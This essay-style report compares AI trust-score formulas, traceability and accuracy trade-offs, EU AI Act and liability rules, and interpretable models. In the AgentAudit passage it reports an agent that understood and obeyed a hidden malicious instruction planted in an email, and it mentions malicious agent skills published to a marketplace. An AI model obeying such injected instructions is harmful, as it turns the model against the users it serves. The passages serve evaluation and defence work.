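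Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the details a company most wants to hide may be the ones an investigator needs. Bekavac and Mayer accept that companies treat ranking weights as confidential, and that publishing every moderation rule would help people evade them. The usual answer is to show the full records to a regulator or auditor instead of the public, which fits Kroll's advice to produce evidence for the people who need it. The public must then rely on the regulator's or auditor's judgement. Outsiders cannot tell from X's release whether secrecy or security justifies a particular omission, so someone independent of X would have to see the missing item to decide.

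## Proposals that score accuracy and traceability together

A hospital that values both accuracy and good records still has to choose between System O and System T. Several researchers have proposed formulas for a trust score to help with choices like this.

### Weighted sums and a cap

Most of these formulas score a system on several properties, weight each score by how much that property matters, and add up the results. In a 2021 draft, NIST did this with nine properties, including accuracy, explainability and accountability. It then multiplied the total by one factor for how easy the system is to use and another for how readily the user trusts AI. A better interface would therefore raise the result, which fits NIST's aim of modelling whether people will trust a system, not whether they should. NIST offered the arithmetic only as an illustration.

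*ComplAI* (2022) uses a similar sum to produce an "AI Trust factor" for a company's own models. The company's experts choose the weights, so explainability might count more in a model that predicts disease than in one that predicts which customers will leave.

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, score AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. Their program reads the trace, a full record of what an agent did, and gives it ten scores from 0 to 100:

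trust score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₁₀S₁₀

The weights add up to 1. The two largest, 0.15 each, are for whether the user's instructions reached the agent unaltered and whether its tools returned correct results. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with nine perfect scores and a zero for security would get 92 out of 100.

Nag and colleagues noticed this problem and added a cap. If an agent scores 29.9 or less for security, for reporting its tools' results faithfully or for keeping to the expected sequence of steps, its total cannot exceed 30. The cap stops good scores from hiding a serious failure, but it also means that a tiny difference in one score can greatly change the total. An agent with nine perfect scores would get a total of 94.4 if its security score were 30, but only 30 if it were 29.9.

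Five language models each attempted nine tasks once. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 and GPT-5 averaged 80.6, but GPT-5 hit the cap on two tasks. On the other seven, their averages were 95.6 and 95.0, so those two runs account for nearly all of the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every trace, including its own.

One of those two tasks used an email with a hidden malicious instruction. AgentAudit labelled Claude Sonnet 5 as having understood and obeyed the instruction, but gave it a score of 91. It labelled GPT-5 as having avoided the harm only through incompetence, and gave it a score of 30. The label and the score can't both be good guides to which model was safer. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found a similar problem in arithmetic and chemistry tasks, where automatic labels could be correct under the labelling rules and still misdescribe the trace.

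The formula cannot be used without an agent's trace, because the program cannot assess the agent's planning, memory or use of tools without it. None of the ten scores measures how good an agent's records are, but an agent that kept as few as System O could not get a full score.

### Scoring where software comes from

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, includes traceability to a maker in the score itself. A skill is an add-on, often from a third party, that lets an agent do something new, such as search a database. Early in 2026 attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on one marketplace, so users have good reason to ask where a skill came from. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, scores four things from 0 to 1:

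trust = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

The provenance score reflects whether a known author signed the skill, and the behaviour score reflects what an automated inspection of the skill found. The community score reflects how widely people use the skill and what problems they report, and the history score reflects past security failures.

SkillFortify then multiplies the result by the score of the skill's least trusted dependency. A skill scoring 0.9 that relies on another scoring 0.5 ends up with 0.45. The score also halves about every 69 days unless someone updates the skill.

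Good scores can still make up for a bad one. If the inspection found a critical violation, the behaviour score would be 0, but a skill with perfect scores for everything else would still get 0.70 overall, which is "community verified" on Bhardwaj's scale. With a behaviour score of 0.2, it would get 0.76 and count as "formally verified".

Bhardwaj tested the formula on ten invented skills, using 100 random sets of weights. Good evidence never lowered a score, as expected of any sum without negative weights. The choice of weights most affected the scores of skills with a mixture of strong and weak signals. SkillFortify's inspection caught 250 of 270 malicious skills in a purpose-built collection and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. This supports the inspection but not the trust score, because Bhardwaj did not check whether skills with higher scores do less harm.

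### Dividing by opacity

*How to build AI you can actually Trust*, a post on a forum for AI developers, proposes a design called CCACS, short for Comprehensible Configurable Adaptive Cognitive Structure. One part of the system makes a guess and other parts explain it, check it against formal rules and block it if it is unsafe. The part that explains the guess also scores it:

causal fidelity score = (causal coherence × evidence weight) ÷ (opacity penalty + 1)

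Causal coherence is how well the model fits formal reasoning, and evidence weight is how stable the supporting signals are. The opacity penalty is higher for black-box designs. A penalty of 1 halves the system's score, and no penalty leaves it unchanged.

In the post's example, a cancer-detection model scores 0.92. If neither term in the numerator can exceed 1, the model's penalty must be below 0.09. The post gives no scale for the penalty, so readers can't work out what an ordinary neural network would score.

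The formula does not include accuracy. A model could reason coherently from stable signals and still be wrong, as the surgeons who favoured radical mastectomy were. The penalty depends on how the model is built, so an opaque system with a perfect log would receive the same penalty as one with no log.

Nobody has tested the formula, so the 0.92 is illustrative. *Architecting trust*, by the originator of CCACS, describes a later version of the design as a conceptual blueprint that still needs to be built and tested.

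### Scoring each output before release

In *Beyond Model-Centric AI*, Al Shehri (2026) scores every output before release. The score is a weighted sum of three parts: whether the output has the right form, what share of the required records is present and valid, and whether the input and the model's confidence look normal. The required records include the model's content-based identifier, the data it used and the time. The system releases outputs with high scores, adds an explanation and a warning to those with intermediate scores, and withholds those with low scores.

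Al Shehri tested this proposal on 284,807 credit-card transactions, a more substantial test than the others have had. The system intercepted 99% of severely altered inputs but only 2% of mildly altered ones. Al Shehri also removed the checks one at a time and found that those comparing inputs with the training data were responsible for most of the interceptions. The records therefore seem to have contributed little to catching errors. They could still help people find out later why an error happened, but the experiment did not measure this.

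### Systems O and T under each formula

The formulas can rank the same systems differently. In a hypothetical example not taken from any of these proposals, system O scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.20 for traceability, while system T scores 0.88 for accuracy and 0.80 for traceability.

| How the scores combine | System O | System T | When O would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.575 | 0.84 | If accuracy had more than about 0.90 of the weight |
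| Product | 0.19 | 0.70 | If accuracy's exponent were over 18 times traceability's |
| Accuracy ÷ (1 + penalty), with a penalty of 1 − traceability | 0.53 | 0.73 | If the penalty were less than about 14% as large |
| Equal-weight sum, capped at 0.30 if traceability is below 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.84 | Not while its traceability stays below 0.30 |
| Highest accuracy among systems with traceability of at least 0.5 | Excluded | 0.88 | If the minimum were 0.20 or lower |

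When the two scores are multiplied, raising one to a power changes its weight. Multiplying also penalizes a very low score more than adding does, because a traceability score of zero makes the total zero however accurate the system is. A cap or a minimum has the same effect on a system that narrowly misses the threshold as on one that misses it by a long way.

T scores higher in every row because it leads by 0.60 in traceability, while O leads by only 0.07 in accuracy. But the two leads are not in the same units. The 0.07 means that T makes 70 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, whereas the 0.60 depends entirely on how someone chose to score record-keeping.

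Suppose the hospital's doctors are right 80% of the time without help, so the hospital gives a system 0 for matching their accuracy and 1 for perfect accuracy. O would then score 0.75 and T would score 0.40. Without any change to either system, O would win the weighted sum if accuracy had more than about 0.63 of the weight, instead of 0.90.

### Traceability as evidence of accuracy

The hospital can avoid choosing a weight by asking what the records show about accuracy. Let p be the probability that the hospital is running the version that the maker tested, and let the fallback accuracy be what the hospital would expect from an unknown version. Then:

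expected accuracy = p × measured accuracy + (1 − p) × fallback accuracy

Suppose the fallback accuracy is 0.60, and p is 0.5 for O and 0.95 for T, because only T logs its version. O's expected accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, and T's is 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.866. A patient who cares only about a correct diagnosis would now have a reason to prefer T.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. O would tie if the hospital were 76% sure that it had the tested version. O would rank first if the fallback accuracy were instead above about 0.80, which is plausible if updates usually make only small changes.

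O's maker could also solve the problem without making O less opaque. If it published a content-based identifier for the version it tested and let the hospital compare this with the running system, p might rise to 0.95, which would bring O's expected accuracy to about 0.93. O would still give no reasons, and its maker would still refuse to answer for errors. The formula is therefore a good way to measure what records contribute to accuracy, but it leaves out the other reasons people want records.

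### Errors that remain uncorrected

Records may also help people correct mistakes. If both test scores hold up, O makes 50 errors in every 1,000 cases and T makes 120. If the hospital corrects 10% of O's errors, 45 remain. To end up with fewer errors using T, it would have to correct more than 75 of the 120, or over 62.5%. Whether records lead to close to that many corrections is an empirical question.

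The calculation favours T because it assumes that a corrected error does no harm. A patient whose doctors find a missed tumour six months late may be much worse off than one whose doctors found it at once. If a corrected error did half as much harm as an uncorrected one, O's 50 errors would do as much harm as 47.5 uncorrected errors. T's errors would do as much harm as 60, even if the hospital corrected all of them.

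T looks better over a longer period, because finding the cause of one error can prevent others. Suppose the faulty measuring program that made T miss a tumour caused 80 of its 120 errors. Once the maker had repaired the program, T would make 40 errors per 1,000 cases, fewer than O. A hospital that expects to use a system for years should therefore ask how quickly the maker finds and fixes faults, as well as how many errors the system makes now.

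### Knowing what a prediction is based on

A prediction is also more useful to someone who knows what information went into it. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have cancer, and a blood test leads the doctor to raise her estimate to 40%. An AI system then also reports a 40% chance of cancer.

If the system relied on the same blood test, the doctor has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. But if it relied only on a scan she has not seen, she has two separate pieces of evidence, each of which multiplies the odds of cancer by six. Together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 36:9, a probability of 80%, provided the two tests tend to go wrong for unrelated reasons.

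The doctor could therefore be right to believe either 40% or 80% after seeing the same output from an equally accurate system. A trust score would not help her decide between them, because she needs to know how much the system's evidence overlaps with her own. She could find that out from a list of the inputs the system used, even if she could not follow the calculation.

### Who chooses the weights

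The most obvious objection to trust scores is that their weights are arbitrary. Nag and colleagues admit that theirs still need calibrating against evidence. ComplAI lets companies set the weights, and a company may want its own model to score well.

In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) tries to avoid depending on one set of weights by drawing many sets at random, favouring the user's priorities if there are any, and counting how often each model ranks first. In one comparison of language models, GPT-4 scored highest when robustness was the top priority, but Llama-2 scored highest when the priority was avoiding toxic language or when all the properties counted equally.

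People could compare systems without weights by discarding only those that another system matches or beats on every measure. Steinle found that this never eliminated more than 48% of the models. It would not help the hospital choose between O and T, because O is more accurate and T is more traceable.

If Steinle's method treated every split of the weight between accuracy and traceability as equally likely, T would win about 90% of the time on the original scores and 63% after the change of scale. The method accounts for uncertainty about the weights, but someone still has to decide what counts as a traceability of 0.20.

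Ratings of companies' environmental and social records suggest that this may be the bigger problem. *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71 between different agencies' ratings. That research attributed 56% of the disagreement to how the agencies measured things, 38% to what they chose to include and only 6% to the weights. AI trust scores may differ for other reasons, but two hospitals could agree to give traceability 30% of the weight and still score the same log very differently. Cai and colleagues respond to the disagreement between agencies by proposing a trust formula in which traceable data is one of thirteen parts.

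A user with a clear goal can base the weights on evidence. Al Shehri chose the weights and thresholds that gave the best ratio of the cost of intercepted errors to the cost of running the checks. But with settings fitted to a sample of 20,000 transactions, the system intercepted only 40% of the altered inputs in the full data. A hospital that chose its weights this way would have to assign a cost to a missed tumour, and choose the weights again whenever its patients changed.

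### Counting the same thing twice

Nag and colleagues give a large weight to whether the user's instructions reached the agent unaltered, because a failure there invalidates every later stage. But the scores for those later stages may fall too, so an agent could lose points several times for one mistake when the scores are added together.

The hospital would make a similar error if it lowered O's expected accuracy to 0.775 because O does not record its version, and then marked O down again for poor traceability in a weighted sum. If it does both, the traceability score should cover only the other benefits of records, such as being able to tell a patient what happened.

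*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) examines a score that combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. Testers estimate all three from the same data, so an unusual set of test cases can make all three look better than they are. In one model of German loan applicants, the correlations between the errors in the three estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. If each part contributed equally to the uncertainty, the correct margin of error for the combined score would be about 30% wider than one that treated the parts as independent.

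In simulations, Sokolov and colleagues calculated ranges that should have contained the true score 95% of the time. When they ignored the correlations, the ranges contained it as little as 80% of the time in some simulations and almost always in others. Such errors matter most when a regulator or buyer sets a pass mark. If the mark is 0.80, a system that scores 0.81 may have passed only because of which cases were in the test.

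### Better scores without better systems

Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to raise it whether or not they improve the system. Traceability is easy to fake if the score only measures how many records exist. Al Shehri's formula checks that each record is present and correctly formatted, but not that it is true, so a log with the wrong model name could still receive the full score. Al Shehri suggests having the software sign each record as it creates it, which would make records harder to forge later but would not stop a company from signing false ones.

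Al Shehri also found that the ratio of benefits to costs, used to measure whether the checks were worthwhile, could be misleading. A system that checks less has lower costs, so it can have a better ratio while catching almost no errors. He recommends always reporting the number of errors caught alongside the ratio.

Bhardwaj's formula has a similar weakness. Scores fall when nobody updates a skill, which is sensible if old software has unrepaired faults. But an author could keep a score high by making a trivial change every month, while a well-tested skill that needed no changes would lose half its score in 69 days.

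A score of how much people trust a system is even easier to manipulate. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists a memorable name and a polite smile among the things that can make people trust an agent more. Neither makes the agent's answers more accurate or easier to trace.

Sellers can also invent a score that suits their product. Ferrario imagines a company offering airports two equally accurate face-recognition systems. One is faster, so it scores higher on the company's own index of "system operational adequacy" and costs more. Officials object that the extra speed is useless because passengers are waiting in a queue anyway. They can object only because they know what went into the index. If the company had published only the total score, they might have paid more for the useless speed.

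### Whether accuracy can make up for a missing explanation

In all the weighted sums, a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable for many choices. For example, a hospital might accept slower software if it is more accurate.

Letting a strength offset a weakness in a combined score is harder to defend if the weakness is a failure to give people something they are owed. Suppose Rosa's bank has a trust score of 0.78 and needs 0.80. It could reach 0.80 by explaining its refusals or by making its model slightly more accurate. If Rosa has a right to an explanation, the bank still owes her one after it improves the model. The improvement may mostly benefit other customers, so the bank would be justifying its failure to explain by a benefit that goes largely to other people.

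Including "explainability" in the score would not necessarily protect Rosa. In the score that Sokolov and colleagues examine, the explainability part measures how much a model's predictions change when someone removes some of the information it uses. A bank could do well on that measure without telling Rosa why it refused her.

Mo and colleagues suggest that more trustworthy systems need accountability mechanisms less. That is plausible for routine inspections, since a regulator with limited staff should spend more time on systems that fail often. It is less plausible for compensation, because a patient who loses a year of treatment to a rare error needs help as much as one harmed by a common error.

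A defender of trust scores could reply that people often trade moral requirements against other goods. Courts limit how long a trial can last, even though more time would sometimes lead to a fairer verdict. Vredenburgh's own argument for a right to explanation depends partly on the claim that providing one is a reasonable burden. If the hospital refuses to consider O because of its poor records, London would ask what patients gain in return for the extra errors.

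This reply shows that the burden of meeting a moral requirement matters, but not that a small gain in accuracy can always justify breaking one. In a weighted sum, gains in accuracy offset any loss of traceability at a fixed rate, whether the loss is one timestamp or the last record of who approved the system. If some records are essential and others only useful, the hospital would do better to require the essential ones and use a score only to choose among the systems that have them.

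## Proposals that set minimum requirements or limit what an opaque system decides

A hospital that required certain records, however accurate a system was, would be setting a minimum instead of calculating a score. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, takes this approach. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements for accuracy, records, information and human oversight, so a maker cannot make up for missing records with extra accuracy.

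### What the AI Act requires

A system can count as high-risk because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring and CV-sorting as examples, and Annex III of the law lists such uses. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that other safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. If Rosa's bank were in the EU, its model would fall under Annex III, while System O would probably fall under Annex I.

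| Article | What it requires | How System O would do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs throughout the system's life, with enough traceability for its purpose | It would fail, because it keeps no such records |
| 13 | Information that lets the hospital interpret the outputs and use them properly | A test score would not be enough |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Doubtful, because doctors see only a diagnosis |
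| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions | It might pass, if the 95% held up in use |

The requirements are formally strict but vague about what would satisfy them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* sets no minimum percentage, so it is unclear whether T's 88% would be "appropriate". *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Other systems need logs that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes and monitor the system after release. The article doesn't mention the software version, although people investigating a missed tumour would almost certainly need it.

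*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers how makers design a system for human oversight. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that the Act's oversight rules also bind the organisations that use the system, because oversight by only one of the two would defeat its purpose. The maker has to supply a system that people can control, and the organisation using it, such as a hospital, has to have someone who questions its outputs.

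The Act also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on makers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, O's maker could put a warning on every screen, but only the hospital could give a radiologist more than 36 seconds per scan.

### Which duties apply now

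As of December 2026, none of the duties in the table applies. They were due to start in August, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Rosa's bank would have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and O's maker until 2 August 2028.

The EU's main reason was that the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching requirement, so the standards should eventually make words like "appropriate" more definite. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

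In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Supporters of stronger accountability could also object to the delay, since hospitals and banks will keep buying systems in the meantime.

Some of those systems may never have to comply, because the duties cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If O's maker sold one copy in July 2028, it could sell identical copies for years without adding logs. Because O keeps no record of its version, an inspector might also struggle to show that its design had changed.

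The exemption extends to other units of the "same type and model". Ferrario had already argued that the Act has a workable way to decide when an updated system has become a new one, but no test of its own for whether two systems running at the same time are the same. It mostly leaves that question to the rules for particular industries.

The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III but not the products in Annex I, so Rosa could use it, but a patient whom O misdiagnosed probably could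 not.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the article refers to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify them as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer group BEUC calls for the right to give people enough information to challenge a decision effectively. The article's phrase "main elements" may or may not guarantee that much.

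### Explaining an automated decision

Older laws already limit how far an organisation can use good results to justify a system. Constantino describes SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data on people's work, taxes, housing and benefits to estimate their risk of committing welfare fraud. The government argued that SyRI helped to catch people who were damaging the economy. A Dutch court still ruled it unlawful, partly because it breached privacy rights and partly because the government would not reveal how it worked.

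The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of an individual result. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, opinion shifted towards the view that it did after an adviser to the EU's highest court read the law as covering both the method behind a score and the reasons for a particular result.

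The court settled much of the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer too great a risk. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company might meet this requirement by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, but not by handing over a complicated formula, because most people could not understand it.

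Rosa could learn, for example, that the bank would have accepted her if her monthly repayments had been £800 instead of £900, which would show her that the bank was still counting her old car loan. The words "actually applied" probably also rule out the kind of justification that Muralidharan and Savulescu propose, in which a second model generates arguments for a decision without showing how the first model reached it.

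The court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot give companies a blanket right to refuse in such cases.

This right applies now, but only to decisions that are automated in the GDPR's sense and significantly affect someone. A lender cannot always avoid it by having an employee approve the result, because the same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 should eventually help people whom the GDPR right does not cover because a person had a real part in the decision.

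### Who pays for a defective system

Liability law can compensate people harmed by an AI system, which an explanation does not do. From 9 December 2026, a new EU Product Liability Directive is due to replace rules dating from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Each member state has to write it into national law.

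The maker of a defective product must compensate people injured by the defect, even if the maker took all reasonable care. Companies that supply a defective component, import the product or substantially modify it can also be liable. A contract cannot take away an injured person's claim, so the disclaimer would not protect O's maker from a patient's lawsuit.

However, a wrong diagnosis does not automatically make O defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect a system sold as 95% accurate to be right every time. Liability for defects is therefore much weaker than a promise to pay £20,000 for every error. The patient would have to prove that O was defective and that the defect harmed her.

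The directive makes this easier when the maker holds most of the evidence. If the patient can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
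- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may only have to show that there was likely a defect or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A maker with poor records could still have an advantage. T's logs might prove that its measuring program was faulty, but O's maker kept no logs to disclose. The AI Act should reduce this advantage from August 2028, because failing to keep logs would then break a mandatory rule and might lead a court to presume a defect. Until then, the patient would have to rely mainly on the rule about complexity.

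The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data. It would not help Rosa, whose only loss is a loan she didn't get.

### Keeping the opaque system out of the final decision

These laws mostly leave organisations free to choose what their AI systems decide. Buijsman would limit that choice by having organisations avoid opaque systems whose output is the decision itself, or close to it, with a person only checking it. They could still use opaque AI for other parts of the work, provided people can fully explain the final decision without mentioning the AI.

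Buijsman does not propose banning opaque systems outright. He accepts that an argument based on results would favour using such a system if it led to better results in practice, despite being hard to supervise and correct. But he doubts this will happen often when people must either follow an output or overrule it, and he thinks the people affected are owed reasons in any case.

The first is a system for patients who may have sepsis. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, whereas an earlier kind of system would predict the risk of sepsis and leave the doctor to agree or disagree. The doctor orders the tests, interprets the results and makes the diagnosis. If the patient's family asks for the reasons for the diagnosis, she can give them the test results.

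Buijsman's second case is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists examine each mammogram. Under the new arrangement, one radiologist and one AI system examined it separately, and a woman could go on to further assessment if either flagged a possible cancer. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and made the screening more sensitive. The AI did not influence the radiologist's reading, and the final diagnosis did not depend on the AI.

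In the third case, a health insurer uses an AI system to score each claim. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores and regularly checks a selection of them. Employees assess the other claims without help from the AI, and they pay many of them. The system can therefore approve a claim but never refuse one, and anyone whose claim is refused can ask a person why.

Rosa's bank could copy the insurer by letting its model approve the easy applications and having a loan officer assess the rest from the applicants' files. If the officer refused Rosa because her debts were too high, he could tell her so, and she could reply that she had paid off the car.

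### Whether the system still influences the decision

In all three cases a person can explain the final decision, but the AI still affects it.

The sepsis system influences which evidence the doctor has. If it never suggests the test for a rare infection that resembles sepsis, she may miss the infection. She could sincerely and sensibly explain her diagnosis from the tests she ordered, but the real reason for the mistake would be that nobody thought of the other test. Buijsman assumes that doctors will stay skilled at choosing tests. A hospital could help them do so by having them write down the tests they want before they see the system's suggestions.

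In the screening case, the AI can send a woman for further assessment by itself. Suppose the radiologist and the AI each wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. Together they would flag 9.75% of healthy women, and the AI alone would have flagged nearly half of those. Doctors could tell these women what the later tests found, but not why the AI flagged them. Most people would probably accept this for a quick second scan, but it is harder to accept if the next step is a biopsy.

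The insurer's employees do not see the scores, but they can infer that the claims they receive are more likely to be invalid. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are invalid, and that the system pays 700 claims, including 10 of the invalid ones. The employees receive the other 300, of which 90 are invalid, or 30% compared with 10% of all claims. The insurer tries to keep employees from becoming more suspicious by presenting the claims as complicated ones that need human attention. It could also mix in 300 randomly chosen claims with high scores, which would lower the share of invalid claims to about 16% but double the number of claims employees have to assess.

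The system also decides who has to go through the slower process. If it gave lower scores to valid claims from one ethnic group, members of that group would wait longer and run a greater risk of a mistaken refusal. Even if each refusal came with a reasonable explanation, the scores would not appear in it, so the insurer would need to compare scores across ethnic groups to find the problem.

Whether this influence matters depends on why people are owed explanations. Chan wants doctors to be able to justify a diagnosis, and the test results let them do that. Vaassen thinks people need to know what caused the decisions that change their lives, so an explanation that left out the AI's part would be incomplete. Buijsman thinks his proposal meets both demands, but it seems to meet Chan's better.

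The arrangement could also weaken people's legal rights. If loan officers made every refusal, a bank could argue that the refusals were neither automated nor based on the AI's output, so neither the GDPR nor Article 86 entitled the applicant to an explanation. This would do little harm if the officers explained their decisions anyway, but it would matter if they had secretly seen the AI's scores, which the applicant would need the bank's records to discover.

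Letting a system approve but not refuse works best when approving one person takes nothing away from anyone else. An insurer can pay every valid claim, but a university with 100 places cannot admit every good applicant. If its AI system filled 80 of the places, everyone else would compete for the other 20, and the system would in effect have refused most of them.

### Outputs that people can check for themselves

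Sometimes an opaque system can settle a question by itself, because anyone can check its answer without knowing where it came from. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard to solve, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, any method that solves every such problem needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ greater than zero.

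The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the earlier ones, and that other researchers published simpler proofs within days.

Someone relying on a proof like this has to trust Lean's checking program and make sure that the formal statement has the intended meaning. They do not need to know how the AI found the proof, which version of the AI it was, or who would answer for a mistake, and the AI does not need a good record. If a system's attempts were independent and only 5% of them produced a correct proof, 100 attempts would include at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time, and the checker would reject the incorrect ones. A hospital that asked for 100 diagnoses of the same patient would have no such way to identify the right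 one.

Some answers are easier to check than others. If a system reports that a 3-SAT problem has a solution, it can provide the solution, and anyone can quickly confirm that it meets every condition. If it reports that there is no solution, nobody knows a short way to prove this in every case. Similarly, a biopsy can confirm a tumour that O has flagged, but doctors do not take biopsies from everyone whose scan O has classified as clear.

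Predictions about what people will do are even harder to check, because the outcome is unknown at the time of the decision. Suppose a model gives Rosa a 30% chance of defaulting. If she gets the loan and repays it, the model could still have been right, since 70% of such borrowers should repay. The bank can test the prediction only against the model's record on a large group of similar borrowers, and that record leaves out everyone the bank refused.

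A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If the bank charged Rosa more interest because the model rated her as risky, the higher payments might cause her to default. For many decisions, people also disagree about what the correct answer is. Mathematicians can write down exactly what a proof has to show, but two managers may disagree about whether someone they hired turned out to be a good employee.

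## Whether explanation costs accuracy, and what people choose when it does

The hospital's choice is hard because System T gives reasons but is right seven percentage points less often than System O. If a company could build a system with T's reasons and O's accuracy, the hospital would have little cause to consider O. Computer scientists disagree about how often such a system can be built.

### What would count as a trade-off

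Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, describes the trade-off in terms of sets. Let H be all the models a developer could choose from, and let C be the interpretable ones among them. If L(h) is the error of model h, then

lowest L(h) in C ≥ lowest L(h) in H

The best interpretable model can match the best model overall but cannot beat it, because the overall comparison includes interpretable models. On Fazelpour's account, a trade-off arises only if every interpretable model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than some small margin. Suppose the best model is right in 95% of cases and the best interpretable one in 94.2%. That gap of 0.8 percentage points is a trade-off for a hospital that cares about differences of half a point, but not for one that ignores differences of less than a full point.

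The inequality doesn't show how large the gap will be for a given task. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, although researchers have proved that some measures of fairness must conflict with one another. A proof would need a precise definition of interpretability, and nobody has found one that suits every field.

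### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a "myth". The claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like age or income. Rudin traces a well-known graph of the trade-off to a funding announcement from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The graph had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

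Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

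The program that found these rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take too long to be practical, but mathematical shortcuts let the program finish in under a minute on the Florida data. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise to build, but thinks they are worth the extra effort for important decisions.

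A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes, an advantage that a test on clean data would not measure. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is a poor test of whether complexity improves accuracy, though, because it is more secret than complicated. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy did not make predictions more accurate, but not that simple models can match complex ones. Rudin has better evidence that they can from other studies of reoffending, where interpretable methods and standard machine learning did about equally well.

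Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find faults in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were simple.

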